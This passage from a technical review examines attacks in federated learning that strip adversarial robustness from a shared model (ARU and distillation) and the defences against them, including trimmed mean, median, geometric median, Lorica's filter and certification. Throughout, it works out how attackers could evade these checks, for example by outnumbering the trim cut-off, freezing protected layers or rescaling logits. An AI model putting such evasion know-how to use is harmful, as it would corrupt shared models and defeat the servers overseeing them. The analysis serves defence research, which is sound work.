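To check this, Kim and colleagues mixed the weights of a FAT model and a FedAvg model in varying proportions and tested the mixtures. On all four datasets, robust accuracy fell gradually as the share of the FedAvg model grew, while clean accuracy stayed high. This is the most convincing evidence for the gradual attack because it tests almost exactly the path that the attackers want to take. However, honest updates would pull the real path away from the straight line between the two models.

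Kim and colleagues also compared the two models layer by layer. They fed both versions of each layer the same input and measured the cosine similarity of the outputs, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most layers scored above 0.95. On CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers scored lowest, one near the start of the network and one near the end. When they instead gave only the first layer the same input and let each network run on its own, small early differences grew from layer to layer and led to large discrepancies for adversarial inputs.

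They take the high scores as a sign that a gradual attack can stay inconspicuous. That is a weak inference on its own.

Two outputs of equal length with a similarity of 0.95 differ by about 32% of that length, and such differences can add up across the many layers of a deep network. Aggregation rules also compare weights, and two layers can give similar outputs while their weights are far apart.

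#### Swapping layers

If most layers are nearly the same in both models, the few that differ might account for the robustness. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing those layers of the FAT model with the corresponding FedAvg layers. They replaced five of 21 layers in the image models and one of five in the FakeNewsNet model.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, FAT → swapped (%) | Robust accuracy, FAT → swapped (%) |
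|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5 → 57.2 | 42.7 → 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.5 → 27.9 | 10.6 → 0.8 |
| CelebA | 80.9 → 76.6 | 51.6 → 10.1 |
| FakeNewsNet | 72.8 → 78.1 | 38.0 → 14.6 |

Robust accuracy collapsed on every dataset, and Kim and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on a small subset of layers. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because clean accuracy also fell, by 23 points. The new layers evidently didn't fit the rest of the network, and a damaged network will do worse on perturbed images too. The CelebA result is better evidence, because robust accuracy fell by 41.5 points and clean accuracy by only 4.3. On FakeNewsNet, clean accuracy rose while robust accuracy fell.

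Swapping five of the similar layers would be a useful control. If robust accuracy stayed intact, the conclusion would be much better supported. Without that comparison, it remains possible that robustness depends on the whole network and that disturbing any part of it does similar harm. This matters in practice because an attacker who needed to change only a few layers could send smaller updates, and a server could concentrate its defence on those layers.

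#### Results without a defence

Kim and colleagues ran the gradual attack against plain averaging on all four datasets. Robust accuracy dropped greatly within a few rounds on each one, while clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 79%. For the two CIFAR datasets, they began the attack after 150 rounds of FAT instead of 200, arguing that a real attacker would start before training had fully converged.

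How much this means depends on how robust the model was beforehand, and the table above gives robustness after full training. The CIFAR-10 and CelebA models had a fair amount of robustness to lose. The CIFAR-100 model classified only 10.6% of attacked images correctly even when every client was honest. The FakeNewsNet model's 38.0% is worse than the result of giving every article the more common label, which is right at least half of the time and can't be changed by any perturbation. ARU therefore had little worthwhile robustness to remove on CIFAR-100 or FakeNewsNet.

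The attack may have been easier because honest clients generated new adversarial examples only every ten rounds, presumably to save computation. In the protocol of Zizzo and colleagues, clients generate them for every batch. If the attackers remove most of the robustness within a few rounds, honest clients spend much of that time training on examples that PGD computed for an earlier model. More recent examples might have helped them counter the attack more effectively.

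### How far the results carry

All the robustness figures come from PGD with ten steps, which is a weak test by current standards. PGD can miss adversarial examples, but the ones it finds are real, so the score of 0.4% after the attack is solid evidence that the model has almost no robustness left. The 42.7% before the attack could be too high. A stronger test would probably shrink the measured loss, but it wouldn't raise the attacked model's score.

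Kim and colleagues also use a different perturbation budget from most of the other studies, limiting the $L_2$ norm to 4 in testing and 4.5 in training. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows an $L_2$ norm of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, so their budget permits much larger changes overall. For FakeNewsNet, they perturb the numbers that a language model computes from an article, with a budget of 0.1. A real attacker would have to find wording that shifts those numbers in the right way. Kim and colleagues suggest that inserted phrases could do this, but they don't test it.

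Using small networks probably affects extraction more than replacement. The algebra of model replacement is the same for a network of any size. But a larger network needs more data to reach good clean accuracy, so five clients might find it harder to produce a convincing $R$.

The experiments simulated federations of 20 to 50 clients on a rented cloud machine. The paper's standard deviations measure how accuracy varies from client to client. They don't show how much the results would change with another data split, because the researchers used one fixed random seed for splitting the data. Real quorums can also be much larger. A lone attacker in a quorum of 1,000 equal clients would need to scale its update by a factor of 1,000 to fully replace the global model, which a server limit on update size could prevent.

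*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* notes that a backdoor from a single client may gradually vanish as the model forgets it. The effect of ARU should fade even faster, since honest clients' adversarial training counteracts it. An attacker would therefore do best to attack just before training ends or to keep attacking until then.

### Comparison with the 2020 distillation attack

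Kim and colleagues' claim that no existing attack undermined adversarial training in this way is wrong if taken broadly. The distillation attack of Zizzo and colleagues had already replaced a robust global model with a non-robust one in 2020.

ARU still differs from the attack by Zizzo and colleagues, which used nearly half of the clients against a server running Krum and lowered clean accuracy. ARU works against a server that uses plain averaging, and it needs one client if a non-robust model is available, or about five if the attackers must extract one. With a good $R$, it raises clean accuracy. Kim and colleagues also seem to have been the first to show how clients can turn the robust model they receive into the non-robust one they need.

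ARU is easier to detect than distillation. A distilled model can pass a standard PGD test, but the ARU model scored 0.4%, so a server with a few hundred labelled images could expose ARU in a single test. The two methods could be combined, because the algebra of model replacement holds for any $R$, and a client could therefore upload a scaled version of a distilled model instead of an ordinary one. Leftover honest updates might spoil the distillation, and there appears to be no published test of the combination.

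## Experiments with aggregation rules as a defence

Adversarial robustness unhardening (ARU) easily replaced the global model when the server took a plain average of the updates, so the obvious defence is an aggregation rule that limits extreme updates. Such rules had mixed results in earlier simulations. Krum selected a distilled model in a 2020 simulation, while Bulyan kept most of the robustness under an ordinary poisoning attack. Kim and colleagues tested ARU against the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and a hybrid of the two.

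The cut-off in the trimmed mean is the share of values the server drops at each end. With 40 clients and a cut-off of 0.05, the server sorts the 40 values for each weight, drops the two lowest and two highest, and averages the other 36.

### The one-shot attack

In the 2025 tests, one client tried to replace the global model in a single round. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. The trimmed mean used a cut-off of 0.05.

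| Dataset | No attack, plain average | Attack, trimmed mean | Attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5 / 42.7 | 81.1 / 42.3 | 80.9 / 41.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.5 / 10.6 | 41.7 / 9.9 | 41.9 / 9.3 |
| CelebA | 80.9 / 51.6 | 79.6 / 46.5 | 78.6 / 48.1 |
| FakeNewsNet | 72.8 / 38.0 | 69.7 / 36.9 | 67.0 / 38.6 |

The trimmed mean and the median both stopped nearly all of the attack. In the earlier example, a lone attacker had to upload 1.70 for a weight that was 0.50 for everyone else. The trimmed mean drops such a value, and the median shifts no more than it would if the attacker had uploaded 0.60.

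The largest loss of robust accuracy was about five points, on CelebA under the trimmed mean. Kim and colleagues report results for these rules without attackers only on CIFAR-10, so some of this loss may come from the rule itself. The median may likewise account for some of the almost six-point drop in clean accuracy on FakeNewsNet.

### The gradual attack against the trimmed mean

The gradual attack did far more damage. In this attack, $\beta$ sets how far the attackers try to move the global model towards their non-robust model $R$ in each round. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 model after 20 rounds. Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 83% throughout, so a server that measured only clean accuracy would not have detected the attack.

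| Attackers (of 40) | Cut-off | Values dropped at each end | $\beta$ | Calculated distance to $R$ still left (%) | Measured robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 36 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.2 | 25 | 12.1 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the gradual attack "handily bypasses the trimmed-mean defense". But in every row of the table, there are more attackers than values dropped at each end, and a trimmed mean only protects the model when there are no more attackers than that. For example, if the server drops four values at each end, it removes all the extreme values sent by four attackers on the same side, but with a fifth attacker, one extreme value survives for every weight.

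The surviving values are enough to explain the results. Suppose that the attackers' values are the most extreme ones for every weight and that honest clients don't move the model. In the first row, three of the five malicious values survive, and the server averages them with 33 honest ones. Each attacker uploads a change that is $8 \times 0.3 = 2.4$ times the distance from the global model to $R$. The average therefore moves by

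$$\frac{3 \times 2.4}{36} = 0.2$$

of that distance in each round. After 20 rounds, $0.8^{20}$ or about 1% of the distance is left. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table. Where it leaves about 1% of the distance, measured robust accuracy was also about 1%, and where it leaves a quarter or a third, robust accuracy was about 12%. The calculation is crude, because honest clients do pull the model back, and because more malicious values survive for weights on which they aren't extreme. It still separates the two strong attacks from the two weaker ones.

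The table shows that underestimating the number of attackers by one can greatly reduce robust accuracy. In the second row, the server was configured for four attackers but faced five, and robust accuracy ended at 12.0%, compared with 42.7% for the fully trained model. The table doesn't show that ARU defeats a trimmed mean configured for the right number of attackers, but a server usually can't know that number. It could choose a cut-off of 0.25 to be safe against ten, but it would then drop half of all values in every round, including those from honest clients with unusual data.

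#### Attacks within the limit

In two results, the attackers may not have outnumbered the dropped values. One is a plot for CIFAR-100, where the federation had 50 clients instead of 40. A cut-off of 0.2 then drops ten values at each end, which matches the number of attackers. Kim and colleagues report that lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 allowed the ten attackers to "somewhat bypass" the rule.

With ten attackers among 50 clients, each attacker multiplies the difference between $R$ and the global model by $5\beta$. At $\beta = 0.2$, they upload $R$ itself. At 0.1, they upload a model halfway between the global model and $R$, and more of its weights fall inside the range of honest values, where the server doesn't drop them. The counting argument guarantees only that each weight stays within the honest range. Small shifts in many weights can still remove robustness, as with the linear classifier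 earlier. However, the CIFAR-100 model started with only 10.6% robust accuracy, so the result is weak evidence of a serious loss.

The other possible exception is in the 2023 workshop version, where five of 40 clients used an extracted $R$ and the server used a trimmed mean with a cut-off of 0.15. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 66.2% to 20.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.2%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 42.8% to 29.3%. If the cut-off applies to each end, as in the 2025 version, the server dropped the six highest and six lowest values on CIFAR-10 and should have been safe from five attackers.

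The workshop paper describes the cut-off less clearly, and 0.15 could also be the total share of values that the server dropped. In that case, the server dropped three values at each end, and two of the five malicious values remained for each weight. Since each attacker multiplies the difference by 8, these two values would have moved the model nearly halfway to $R$ in a single round ($2 \times 8/34 = 0.47$), which fits a drop to 20.9% rather well. If the server instead dropped six values at each end, the result would be the best evidence that ARU can defeat a correctly configured trimmed mean, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

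### The median

The median did much better. In the workshop experiment with five attackers, it kept 62.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 66.2% and 42.8% without an attack.

The 2025 version tested the gradual attack with larger groups of attackers. Each attacker raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The median generally withstood the attack until more than half of the clients were malicious (more than 20 of 40 on CIFAR-10). Smaller groups caused slight losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Kim and colleagues think these losses may occur because a non-robust model with high clean accuracy is close to the average of the honest clients' models.

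Some loss is expected even without this closeness, because a minority can shift the median without controlling it. If ten of 40 clients send very high values for a weight, the median falls between the 20th and 21st of the 30 honest values instead of between the 15th and 16th. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, this moves the median up by about 0.4 standard deviations. With five attackers, the shift is about 0.2. Over many rounds, such shifts could remove some robustness, although honest clients' training would work against them.

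Some of the slight loss in the gradual tests could also come from switching aggregation rules. The server used plain averaging until the attack began and only then switched to the robust rule, and a median over clients with different data may not train as good a model as an average. A run that switched rules without any attackers would separate this effect from that of the attack. Using the robust rule from the first round would also be more realistic, because a server doesn't know when an attack will start.

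### The hybrid rule

Kim and colleagues also found that a robust and a non-robust model gave similar outputs in most layers and very different outputs in a few. They therefore propose a compromise between the two rules, using the median for five of the image network's 21 layers and the trimmed mean for the other 16. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against the same four attacks.

| Attackers (of 40) | Cut-off | $\beta$ | Robust accuracy, trimmed mean (%) | Robust accuracy, hybrid (%) |
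|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12.0 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 12.1 | 23.7 |

The hybrid rule raises robust accuracy by 7 to 12 points, which Kim and colleagues call a significant reduction in the attack's effectiveness. The model still keeps only a fifth to a little over half of the 42.7% robust accuracy it had after honest training. The full median did far better when attackers were in the minority.

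These figures also cast doubt on the idea behind the rule. In the layer-swapping experiment, putting five non-robust layers into a robust model cut robust accuracy to 8.3%, which suggested that robustness is located in those layers. The hybrid rule nearly reverses that experiment, because it largely protects the five layers and lets the attackers change the rest. Under the stronger attacks, robust accuracy still fell to about 8%. Damaging either group of layers therefore seems enough to destroy robustness.

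To use the hybrid rule, a server would also have to find the right layers. Kim and colleagues found them by comparing a model from federated adversarial training (FAT) with one from ordinary federated training, but a server running FAT normally has only the FAT model. It could train the ordinary model in a separate federation, which would require another full training run, or fine-tune a copy of the global model on public images without adversarial examples and see which layers change. The server might not have to repeat this for every task. The swapping experiment used the same five layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, so the choice may depend more on the network's architecture than on the data. The hybrid rule itself has results only for CIFAR-10.

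The attackers in these tests ran the attacks designed for the trimmed mean, with the same numbers of clients and the same $\beta$, and didn't adapt them to the hybrid rule. An attacker who knew the rule could freeze the five protected layers while extracting $R$, so that all the changes fell in the 16 layers with the weaker defence. $R$ would then match the global model exactly in the protected layers, and the median would have nothing to reject. Given how much robustness the unadapted attack removed, the adapted attack would probably work at least as well.

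### The privacy argument against the median

Although the median works best, Kim and colleagues look for a compromise because of privacy. They argue that a server can have only two of three things: robustness to malicious clients, privacy for the clients' updates, and little communication. In their account, the trimmed mean is private and needs little communication because it is a linear function of the updates, while the median violates privacy because the server has to compare individual values. They therefore concentrate on the trimmed mean.

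The argument is wrong about the trimmed mean, which is not linear. Under a linear rule, adding two sets of updates client by client gives the sum of the two results. Suppose three clients send 0, 1 and 5 for one weight, and the server drops one value at each end. The result is 1. If they send 5, 1 and 0 for another weight, the result is again 1. Adding the two sets client by client gives 5, 2 and 5, which have a trimmed mean of 5 rather than the 2 that a linear rule would return.

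The server has to compare the clients' values to decide which ones to drop. According to the workshop version, both the trimmed mean and the median sort these values for every weight. The median is the trimmed mean with the largest possible cut-off. With 40 clients, dropping 19 values at each end leaves the middle two, and their average is the median. Any privacy objection to one rule therefore applies to the other.

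Kim and colleagues credit the three-way trade-off to the 2022 journal version of *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, which Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui first released in 2019. In the 2019 version, Pillutla and colleagues point out that the cryptography behind secure aggregation is most efficient for linear functions such as the weighted mean. They say it's unclear how to securely run several robust methods with nonlinear rules, including those in the 2018 study by Yin and colleagues, which covers the trimmed mean and the median. The 2019 version therefore doesn't class the trimmed mean as a private method.

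This also removes the hybrid rule's main advantage. Kim and colleagues say that the rule greatly reduces the privacy violation because the server examines only five layers. But the server also has to sort the clients' values in the other 16 layers to trim them. A federation that accepts this loss of privacy could use the median in every layer.

The workshop paper's better objection is that the median can't weight clients by how much data they hold. An ordinary median counts a client with 20 images as much as one with 600, which may hurt when clients' data differ a lot. Weighted medians exist, but they give more influence to a malicious client that overstates the size of its dataset.

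#### A median that works with secure aggregation

Pillutla and colleagues offer a way to combine robustness with secure aggregation. Their rule, the geometric median, works on whole models instead of one weight at a time. It picks the point $z$ with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the clients' models $w_k$:

$$\min_z \sum_k \alpha_k \,\|z - w_k\|$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is client $k$'s share of the data. A plain average minimises squared distances, so one very distant model can shift it a long way. With unsquared distances, a model's pull does not depend on how far away it is.

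The server can find this point without seeing any individual model:

1. It sends its current estimate $z$ to the clients.
2. Each client divides its share $\alpha_k$ by the distance between $z$ and its own model. This gives the client's weight. (A tiny minimum distance prevents division by zero.)
3. Secure aggregation computes the average of the models with these weights, and the server takes the result as its new estimate.

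A client whose model is ten times as far from the estimate as another client's gets a tenth of the weight. Three repetitions were enough in practice, so the rule requires three times as much communication as plain averaging. This fits the three-way trade-off, since the server gets robustness and privacy but needs more communication.

The geometric median tolerates malicious clients with up to half of the total weight, and there is a formula for how far they can move it. If their share is $\theta$, the result is at most

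$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times as far from any chosen point as the furthest honest model is. The factor is about 2.3 for five malicious clients among 40, 3 for ten, and 21 for nineteen. In simulations with ordinary training, Pillutla and colleagues had corrupted clients send updates that reversed the sign of the plain average. FedAvg diverged in almost all of these runs, while training with the geometric median converged. When the corruption was only in the clients' data, the two did about equally well on neural networks.

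However, the method has a serious gap as a defence against ARU. Each client calculates its own weight in step 2, and under secure aggregation the server can't check it, so a malicious client could report a huge weight for a model far from all the others. Pillutla and colleagues explicitly exclude this case by assuming that corrupted clients may send any model but follow the aggregation procedure honestly. They state that no rule built from secure averages can withstand clients that don't, and suggest that secure hardware on the clients' devices could enforce honest behaviour. Without such hardware, an ARU attacker who can rewrite the training code could presumably rewrite the weight calculation too.

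The bound also limits only $L_2$ distance, which doesn't guarantee robustness. Kim and colleagues did not include the geometric median in their tests.

### When only some honest clients train adversarially

Robust aggregation rules can make the global model less robust even when every client is honest. In a real federation, some devices may be too slow for adversarial training. Kim and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10. They compared an even split, in which adversarial examples made up 40% of every client's training data, with an uneven one, in which only 15 of the 40 clients could make adversarial examples. The total number of adversarial examples was about the same in both, so those 15 clients must have trained almost entirely on adversarial examples and the other 25 on none.

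Splitting the data unevenly rather than evenly reduced the model's robustness by 14% under the trimmed mean and 20% under the median. It isn't clear whether these are percentage points or relative reductions. Each figure compares the two splits under the same rule, so part of this loss might also occur under plain averaging.

Kim and colleagues explain that when some clients have more adversarial examples than others, honest clients' data, and therefore their updates, differ more. They cite 2021 work by Hong and colleagues on sharing robustness between clients in the same kind of federation. A simplified example shows why this is bad for robust aggregation. Suppose adversarial training moves a certain weight from 0 to 1, while ordinary training leaves it at 0. Fifteen clients send 1 and 25 send 0.

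| Rule | Result for the weight |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.375 |
| Trimmed mean, cut-off 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Trimmed mean, cut-off 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Median | 0 |

The 15 clients doing the useful work are a minority with unusual values, so to the server they resemble a group of attackers. The median excludes their values completely, and the trimmed mean drops some of them. In practice their values would overlap with those of the other clients, so the losses would be much smaller than in the example, but the median would still lose more than the trimmed mean, as it did in the experiment.

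Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ARU would be more effective in realistic settings. The experiment had no attackers, so it shows a drawback of the two rules but doesn't test this conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible, because ARU attackers upload models that resemble the result of ordinary training. If 25 honest clients are also doing ordinary training, the malicious values will often be close to the middle of the list. A server in this position might do better to ask each client to make fewer adversarial examples than to rely on a few clients to make them all.

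### Lorica's filter for malicious clients

Qi and colleagues encountered the same problem with honest outliers. In their test with one malicious client among 15, averaging only the updates that lay close together gave higher clean and robust accuracy than averaging all of them. They warn, however, that this method can also exclude honest clients with unusual data, and so lose what the model could have learned from them. Their system, Lorica, tries to compare each client with similar clients instead of with all the others.

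Lorica's clients share only the parameters they add to a pretrained model, about 1 million for a model with 85 million. The server then does the following:

1. It measures the distance from each client's parameters to those of its five nearest neighbours, and gives more weight to clients whose neighbours are close.
2. It groups similar clients into clusters.
3. In each cluster, it takes the coordinate-wise median as the centre and measures each client's distance $\psi_i$ from it.
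4. It rejects clients that are unusually far from their cluster's centre and averages the rest, weighted by the closeness from step 1 and by the amount of data.

A client passes step 4 if

$$\psi_i \le \mathrm{median}(\psi) + \kappa \cdot \mathrm{MAD}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the distances in the cluster usually vary, and $\kappa$ sets how strict the filter is. Suppose five clients are at distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 5.0 from the centre. The median is 1.2, the MAD is 0.2, and with $\kappa = 3$ the limit is 1.8. The server rejects the client at 5.0, but would have accepted it at 1.7.

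In the tests, 5% to 15% of the 15 clients, or one or two clients, were malicious. They either flipped labels or used MPAF, an attack in which fake clients send manipulated updates. Qi and colleagues compared Lorica with their earlier system, Sylva, combined with either a median or a trimmed mean. They report that Lorica had higher clean and robust accuracy on all four datasets, and that Sylva's results got worse as the share of malicious clients grew.

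The paper reports the results in charts, and the comparison favours Lorica for reasons unrelated to the filter. Even without malicious clients, Lorica scored 1.8 points higher than Sylva in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points higher in robust accuracy. Measuring the filter's contribution would require putting the median or the trimmed mean into Lorica itself. The improvements in the paper's abstract, 55.0% in clean accuracy and 35.3% in robustness, match Lorica's relative gains over FedAvg with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in a test where every client was honest, so they don't measure performance against malicious clients either.

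Neither of the two attacks targets robustness while preserving clean accuracy, so Lorica's performance against ARU is unknown. Each client keeps its own final classification layer, which might help because attackers can't change it. But the shared model learns its robustness in the added parameters, which are open to attack.

Colluding attackers could also exploit the clusters. If several of them send nearly identical updates, those updates are one another's nearest neighbours, which raises their weight in step 1. If the updates form their own cluster, they also determine its centre and pass the filter. This is more likely with the groups of five or ten attackers that carried out ARU than with one or two. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that colluding or adaptive attackers may evade the filter by imitating honest updates, and suggest adding a reputation system or another anomaly check.

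The proof that training converges assumes that the filtered update equals the honest one on average, so any malicious influence that gets past the filter has to cancel out over time. ARU attackers push the model in the same direction in every round. If their updates passed the filter, this assumption would fail and the proof would no longer apply.

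## Certifying the global model before accepting it

Robust aggregation requires most clients in a quorum to be honest, but a server that picks clients at random can't guarantee this. In the 2021 simulation by Zizzo and colleagues, with 35% of clients malicious and five clients in each quorum, attackers have a majority in about 23% of rounds. They can then install a distilled or backdoored model that passes a standard test with projected gradient descent (PGD).

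Zizzo and colleagues proposed that the server certify each new global model before accepting it. Certifying an image means proving that no perturbation within a given budget changes its label. PGD can miss adversarial examples, and certification can fail on images that are robust, so true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under PGD when both are measured on the same images at the same budget.

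Certification in this section concerns perturbed inputs to a finished model, but research on federated learning often uses "certified" in another sense. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) uses it for defences that guarantee a prediction wouldn't change if malicious clients poisoned their training data within some limit. One of these defences trains many global models on random subsets of clients and takes a majority vote.

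### Pushing a set of inputs through a network

An image has too many permitted perturbations to test them all. Abstract interpretation covers the whole set at once by enclosing it in a simple shape and calculating how each layer of the network transforms that shape. The final shape may be larger than the real set of outputs, but it always contains all of them. If every point in that shape gives the correct label, the network classifies every permitted input correctly.

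The simplest shape is a box, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each number. A zonotope also keeps track of how the numbers depend on one another. It writes each number as

$$\hat{x} = \eta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i e_i, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1$$

Here $\eta_0$ is the centre, and each $e_i$ is an unknown that can take any value between −1 and 1. Several numbers can share an unknown, which is how the zonotope represents how they vary together. A perturbed image has one unknown for each pixel value.

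Zizzo and colleagues give a toy example with two features, each between 0 and 0.5. As a zonotope, they are

$$x_1 = 0.25 + 0.25e_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.25 + 0.25e_2$$

The first layer has the weight rows (2, 1) and (1, −1), so it computes

$$x_3 = 2x_1 + x_2 = 0.75 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2$$

$$x_4 = x_1 - x_2 = 0.25e_1 - 0.25e_2$$

Setting each unknown to its extreme values shows that $x_3$ lies between 0 and 1.5, and $x_4$ between −0.5 and 0.5. A box with these limits has an area of 1.5, but the zonotope's area is only 0.75 because it excludes impossible combinations. For example, $x_3$ can only be 1.5 if both features are 0.5, and then $x_4$ has to be 0. The box would also allow $x_4 = 0.5$.

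So far the calculation is exact. The next step is a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It doesn't change $x_3$, which is never negative. But $x_4$ can be positive or negative, and no single zonotope formula describes both cases.

The 2021 paper handles this with DeepZ, a method that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. DeepZ encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines. When $x_4$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, the output of the ReLU is never below $0.5x_4$ and never above $0.5x_4 + 0.25$. The method takes the line halfway between and adds a new unknown for the distance to either side:

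$$x_6 = 0.5x_4 + 0.125 + 0.125e_3 = 0.125 + 0.125e_1 - 0.125e_2 + 0.125e_3$$

The limits of $x_6$ are now −0.25 and 0.5, although a ReLU can't return a negative number. Every neuron whose input could be positive or negative adds an unknown and some error of this kind. A real network can have thousands of these unknowns, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

To see how this leads to a proof, suppose the two outputs are the scores for two classes, and that the network adds a constant of 0.3 to the first score. The first score minus the second is then

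$$x_3 + 0.3 - x_6 = 0.925 + 0.375e_1 + 0.375e_2 - 0.125e_3$$

The lowest possible value is 0.05, which is positive, so the first class wins for every permitted input and the label is certified. Boxes would give a lowest value of −0.2 and would not certify the label. If the constant is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the zonotope's lowest value is −0.15 and certification fails. The input is still safe, because the true lowest value is 0.1, but the zonotope isn't precise enough to prove it.

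More precise methods take longer. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that DeepPoly, a method based on polyhedra, took about eight times as long as DeepZ in one test on MNIST. A server that certifies a new model every round has good reason to prefer the faster method.

### Certified loss and the acceptance rule

Certified accuracy is the share of checked images that the model classifies correctly and that the server can certify. It says nothing about images that just miss certification, so Zizzo and colleagues add a second measure, the certified loss:

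$$L(z, y) = \max\left(0, \; \max_{q \neq y}\,(z_q - z_y)\right)$$

$z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_q$ is the score of another class. The difference $z_q - z_y$ stands for its upper bound over the zonotope, which is the worst case under any perturbation according to the proof. The loss is zero if the image is certified, and otherwise measures how far the proof falls short. In the toy example, the loss is 0 with a constant of 0.3 and 0.15 with a constant of 0.1.

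In the experiments, the server certified 1,000 labelled images for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10, in addition to the 5,000 on which it measured clean and robust accuracy. It accepts the new global model if

1. clean accuracy, robust accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy are each at least 90% of their values in the previous round, and
2. the mean certified loss has changed by no more than 10%.

Otherwise it skips the round and keeps the old model.

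Read literally, the second condition is odd because it also rejects a model whose certified loss has fallen by more than 10%. Honest clients could easily produce such a drop early in training. Zizzo and colleagues call the rule a baseline, and their attackers wait until the model has nearly converged. A server using the rule from the first round would presumably need to start with a looser version.

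### Detecting the tampered models

The next table compares an honest model with the distilled and backdoored models from the 2021 simulation. Each entry gives certified accuracy in per cent, then mean certified loss. The clients trained with the largest budget shown for each dataset, but the server can choose any budget for certification.

| Dataset | Certified budget | Honest | Distilled | Backdoored |
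|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.4 / 0.15 | 0 / 8,500 | 0 / 50.8 |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 33.4 / 2.72 | 0 / 20,000 | 0 / 96.5 |
| MNIST | 0.25 | 0 / 33.0 | 0 / 44,000 | 0 / 202 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 60 / 0.13 | 0 / 2.1 million | 41 / 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0 / 596 | 0 / 95 million | 0 / 2,300 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0 / 5,400 | 0 / 370 million | 0 / 15,000 |

At a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, the server can easily tell the models apart, because certified accuracy is 91.4% for the honest model and 0% for the backdoored and distilled ones. At 0.25, it can't certify a single image for any of the three, even though each scores above 90% under PGD. At that budget, the server can distinguish them only by their loss, which is about six times as high for the backdoored model as for the honest one, and more than a thousand times as high for the distilled model.

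Certification is harder on CIFAR-10, where the honest model has 60% certified accuracy at 1/255 but none at 4/255, half the budget it trained for. The backdoored model has 41% at 1/255, about two thirds of the honest model's accuracy, so it fails the 90% rule. It would also have failed that rule on its apparent robust accuracy, so certification was only necessary for detecting the other three tampered models.

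Masked gradients don't help the attacker here, because certification doesn't use gradients. Multiplying all the logits by 100 also multiplies their bounds by 100, so the same images are certified as before. Distillation alone therefore can't raise certified accuracy.

The certified loss depends on the size of the logits, so the distilled models' larger logits explain some, but not all, of their high losses. A temperature of 100 would account for a factor of roughly 100, while the distilled MNIST model's loss at a budget of 0.1 is more than 50,000 times the honest model's.

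An attacker could also exploit this dependence on logit size. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by six would lower the backdoored MNIST model's loss at 0.25 from 202 to about 34, close to the honest model's 33, without changing any predicted label. A server that relied on that loss might then accept the model, but one that also checked certified accuracy at 0.1 would still reject it, because that accuracy would remain at zero. Zizzo and colleagues don't test this attack, but the possibility is a good reason to certify at several budgets or to bring the logits to a standard size before measuring the loss.

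The experiments also don't measure how often the server would reject an honest round. The table has one honest model for each dataset, and the paper doesn't report how much certified accuracy and loss vary between rounds without an attack. With only 100 CIFAR-10 images tested, a drop from 60 certified images to 53 is enough to reject a model. If honest training often causes changes of that size, the server would need a looser rule, which would be easier to evade. A looser rule would still catch most of the tampered models in the table because they differ so much from the honest ones.

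### An attacker who knows the certified images

Certification takes time, so the server can check only a limited number of images. Zizzo and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that exploits this limit. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker knows which images the server will certify and has all the other data the server uses for checking. The attacker starts with a distilled model and trains it further to match an honest model's certification results on those images while keeping its gradients masked.

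These two aims conflict. When the attacker trained only for certification, both the distillation and a backdoor disappeared, leaving a robust model. Ordinary adversarial training on the certified images wasn't enough, because although the model learned to classify them correctly, its certified accuracy and loss stayed poor.

The attack did work on MNIST against a server that checked certified accuracy only at a budget of 0.1. The model had high clean accuracy, high accuracy under PGD and the certified accuracy the server expected, but an attacker who scaled the logits could still defeat it at a budget of 0.25. The server was therefore misled about robustness at the larger budget. At 0.1, however, the model did become robust, even on test images the server hadn't certified, and its robustness increased with the number of certified images.

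Matching the certified loss at 0.25 was much harder. The attacker couldn't do this directly and had to increase the budget in small steps. Each increase in the number of images to match also made the attacker's model more robust on other images, until the attack stalled at 500 images, half the number the server certified in these experiments. It hadn't found a solution after 72 hours. On CIFAR-10, the attack never produced a working model, even though the server certified only 100 images.

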